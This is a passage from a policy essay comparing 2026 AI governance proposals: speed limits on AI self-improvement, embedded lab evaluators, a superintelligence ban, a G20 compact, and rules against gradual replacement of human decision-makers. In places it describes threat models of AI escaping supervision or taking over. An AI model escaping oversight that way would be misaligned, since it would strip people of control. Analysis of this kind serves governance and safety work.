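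- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess a frontier model when it starts to train it or use it internally, without waiting for release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government or licensed outside testers would examine the models, with power to block both releases and internal training.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside the labs with about the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors do.
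- **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Capability thresholds.** A company could not train or deploy a stronger model without matching gains in safety and security.

Because these rules would apply inside the labs, they address Ball's worry that companies make the most consequential decisions before they release a model.

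The effect of the speed limit depends on how quickly AI can improve itself. Suppose a lab needs 60 days to build each new model with the help of the previous one. It could go through about six generations a year without a wait, but only about 2.4 with a 90-day wait. If AI became so good at research that each generation took ten days, the lab could go through 36 generations a year without a wait, but fewer than four with one. The rule would slow a lab most when self-improvement was fastest and people had the least time to notice a mistake. A lab could weaken the rule by continuing to use the older model during the wait, or by dividing a large improvement into steps too small to count as significant.

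Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, which in the ten-day case would still allow about 15 generations a year. During that time it will use a new frontier model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable. It has also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, as Lotz (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. These steps are voluntary, and Amodei calls them experiments, so Anthropic could reverse them.

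### A ban and a compact

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. In September they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The headline points to the main difficulty, which is that a list of precursors broad enough to stop superintelligence in time may also cover systems that millions of people already use. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That would be easier to define, though courts would still have to decide how much human involvement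 it takes before an AI system's improvement no longer counts as self-improvement.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to start with an international agreement. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so it is a better forum than a group of Western allies. But the G20 has no court or inspectors, and its declarations do not bind its members, so each government would have to enforce the compact at home.

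People could lose control to a system that escapes supervision or to a small group with obedient machines, or they could lose it gradually as machines replace human decision-makers. Each proposal deals with only part of this problem.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who enforces it | What it helps to block | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's principles | Domination, and harm that nobody can trace | Courts and rival centres of power | Rulers and companies that answer to nobody | AI-run companies that win customers lawfully |
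| Altman and Brockman's limits | AI's lead over people | Nobody named | AI too capable for people to supervise | Replacement of people by AI below the limit |
| Amodei's plan | Frontier training, internal use and release | Government and licensed testers | A sudden loss of control inside a lab | A few labs and one government holding the strongest AI |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence and its precursors | Presumably the new department | A takeover by superintelligence built in America | Foreign projects, and replacement by permitted AI |
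| Burnham's compact | Secrecy and lack of human oversight | Each government | Dangers that companies hide from the public | Governments that sign and do nothing |

### Limits without numbers or enforcers

Constantin pointed out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it or what would happen to a lab that did not. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the limits "can increase over time" as confidence in safety measures increases and human capabilities grow. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes called OpenAI's statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

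That is too harsh, because a limit that moves can still constrain a company. Drug regulators approve new medicines every year, but the manufacturer has to prove its case first and an official can refuse. Downes is right if OpenAI itself decides when it has shown enough, but the lack of a number today is a smaller problem if an independent body decides, since any number the labs chose now might soon look foolish. Linking the limit to human capabilities also fits Ball's hope for people with expanded abilities, who could safely supervise more powerful systems, but a company could claim without evidence that people's abilities had grown.

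The American government's main response so far has the same weakness. At a White House lunch on 29 September, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" accord with President Trump. Görgen objects that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority responsibility for receiving reports or imposing penalties. Amodei is more positive about it because it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. He also believes that good practices can spread without a law. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in it. This could work for practices that attract staff, but is less likely to for a delay that makes a company lose its lead.

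Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the attorney general can already seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that, for example, fails to report a critical safety incident. That is a small sum for a frontier lab, but the reports would give officials facts they now lack. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

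Congress may be slower. Stanton (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI bills have largely stalled. Democrats will control both chambers from January and could pass a bill, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### Rules that suit the largest companies

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to serve itself. Large labs can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than challengers can. If the law also slows everyone at the frontier, the companies already there may keep their positions for longer. Parekh reports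 that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to expect the plan to ruin the company.

Amodei's plan partly answers this by exempting companies well behind the frontier, so a start-up would face none of the new costs until it caught up. The more serious danger is that the evaluators grow too close to the companies. Bank supervision, on which Amodei bases his plan, has a mixed history. After the 2008 financial crisis, the finance scholar David Beim reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. Rotating evaluators between labs, paying them from public funds and publishing their findings would help, though a lab would object to publishing anything a rival could copy.

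### The race with China

A country that limits its own labs may hand the lead to one that doesn't. Amodei gives this reason for rejecting a pause, since he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He notes that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's. If each 60-to-90-day wait set American labs back by its full length and Chinese labs never waited, the lead would be gone after two to six waits. The actual loss would be smaller, because work with older models would continue, and Amodei also wants tighter export controls to slow China down. But each wait would make his plan harder to sustain.

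In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (Rhodes, 2026), Ben Rhodes, President Obama's former deputy national security adviser, attacks how people use this argument. AI companies say only the government can slow them down, the government says the market will set the pace, and both say the race with China prevents them from stopping. Each may sincerely believe this. Together, these claims produce the sense of inevitability that Ball detests, even though every party is making choices.

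Rhodes's criticism doesn't disprove the rivalry, but rivals have agreed to limit dangerous technologies before, even without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no system for checking whether members complied, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. The United States and China have taken a first step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline can help contain an accident, but detecting whether either country is secretly training a forbidden model would require inspectors or reliable ways to monitor large data centres.

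### Who restrains the enforcer?

Any government strong enough to enforce these rules could abuse them. Officials who can block training runs could approve a friendly company's run and delay a critic's. Evaluators inside a lab could learn secrets that intelligence agencies want. There is already reason to worry, because the Department of War declared Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year. A ban that covered companies but exempted the armed forces would create the government monopoly that Ball opposes.

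The records in the orchid case pose the same problem on a smaller scale. If the government kept the register of who controls which agent, it could find out who had used AI to organise a protest. It would be safer for providers to hold the names and for judges to approve each request for them.

Legislators could apply the same separation to frontier models. One body could test a model and a second could decide whether the company may proceed, with a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal. This would be slower than giving one agency all the power, and in an emergency the delay could do harm. Ball prefers modest collective action partly because he fears such agencies, but a regulator too weak to abuse its power might also be unable to stop OpenAI.

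### Replacement below every threshold

The four other proposals focus on the most capable systems, so they would do little about gradual replacement. A company could obey every rule in Amodei's plan and still replace its managers with a model that passed all its tests. Ball's principles come closer to addressing it, because he wants human institutions to keep primacy at any level of technology. He does not explain how a law could require that.

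The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is a partial example. Since 2018 it has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Under the main exceptions, a person can still ask for a human to step in. A bank might try to avoid the rule by having a clerk approve whatever the computer recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder by ruling, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

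This right gives a borrower someone to argue with, but it does not restore the leverage that soldiers, officials and taxpayers used to have. To restore that leverage, a country would need rules about how its institutions work. It could require the police and the army to keep enough human members that no commander could use force without their cooperation. It could limit how many AI-run companies one person may direct. It could also make the tax office work without AI for a week each year, so that its staff would still know how. None of these rules would depend on how capable AI becomes, but they would all cost money every year, and a finance minister who needed savings would be tempted to cut the tax office's week without AI first.
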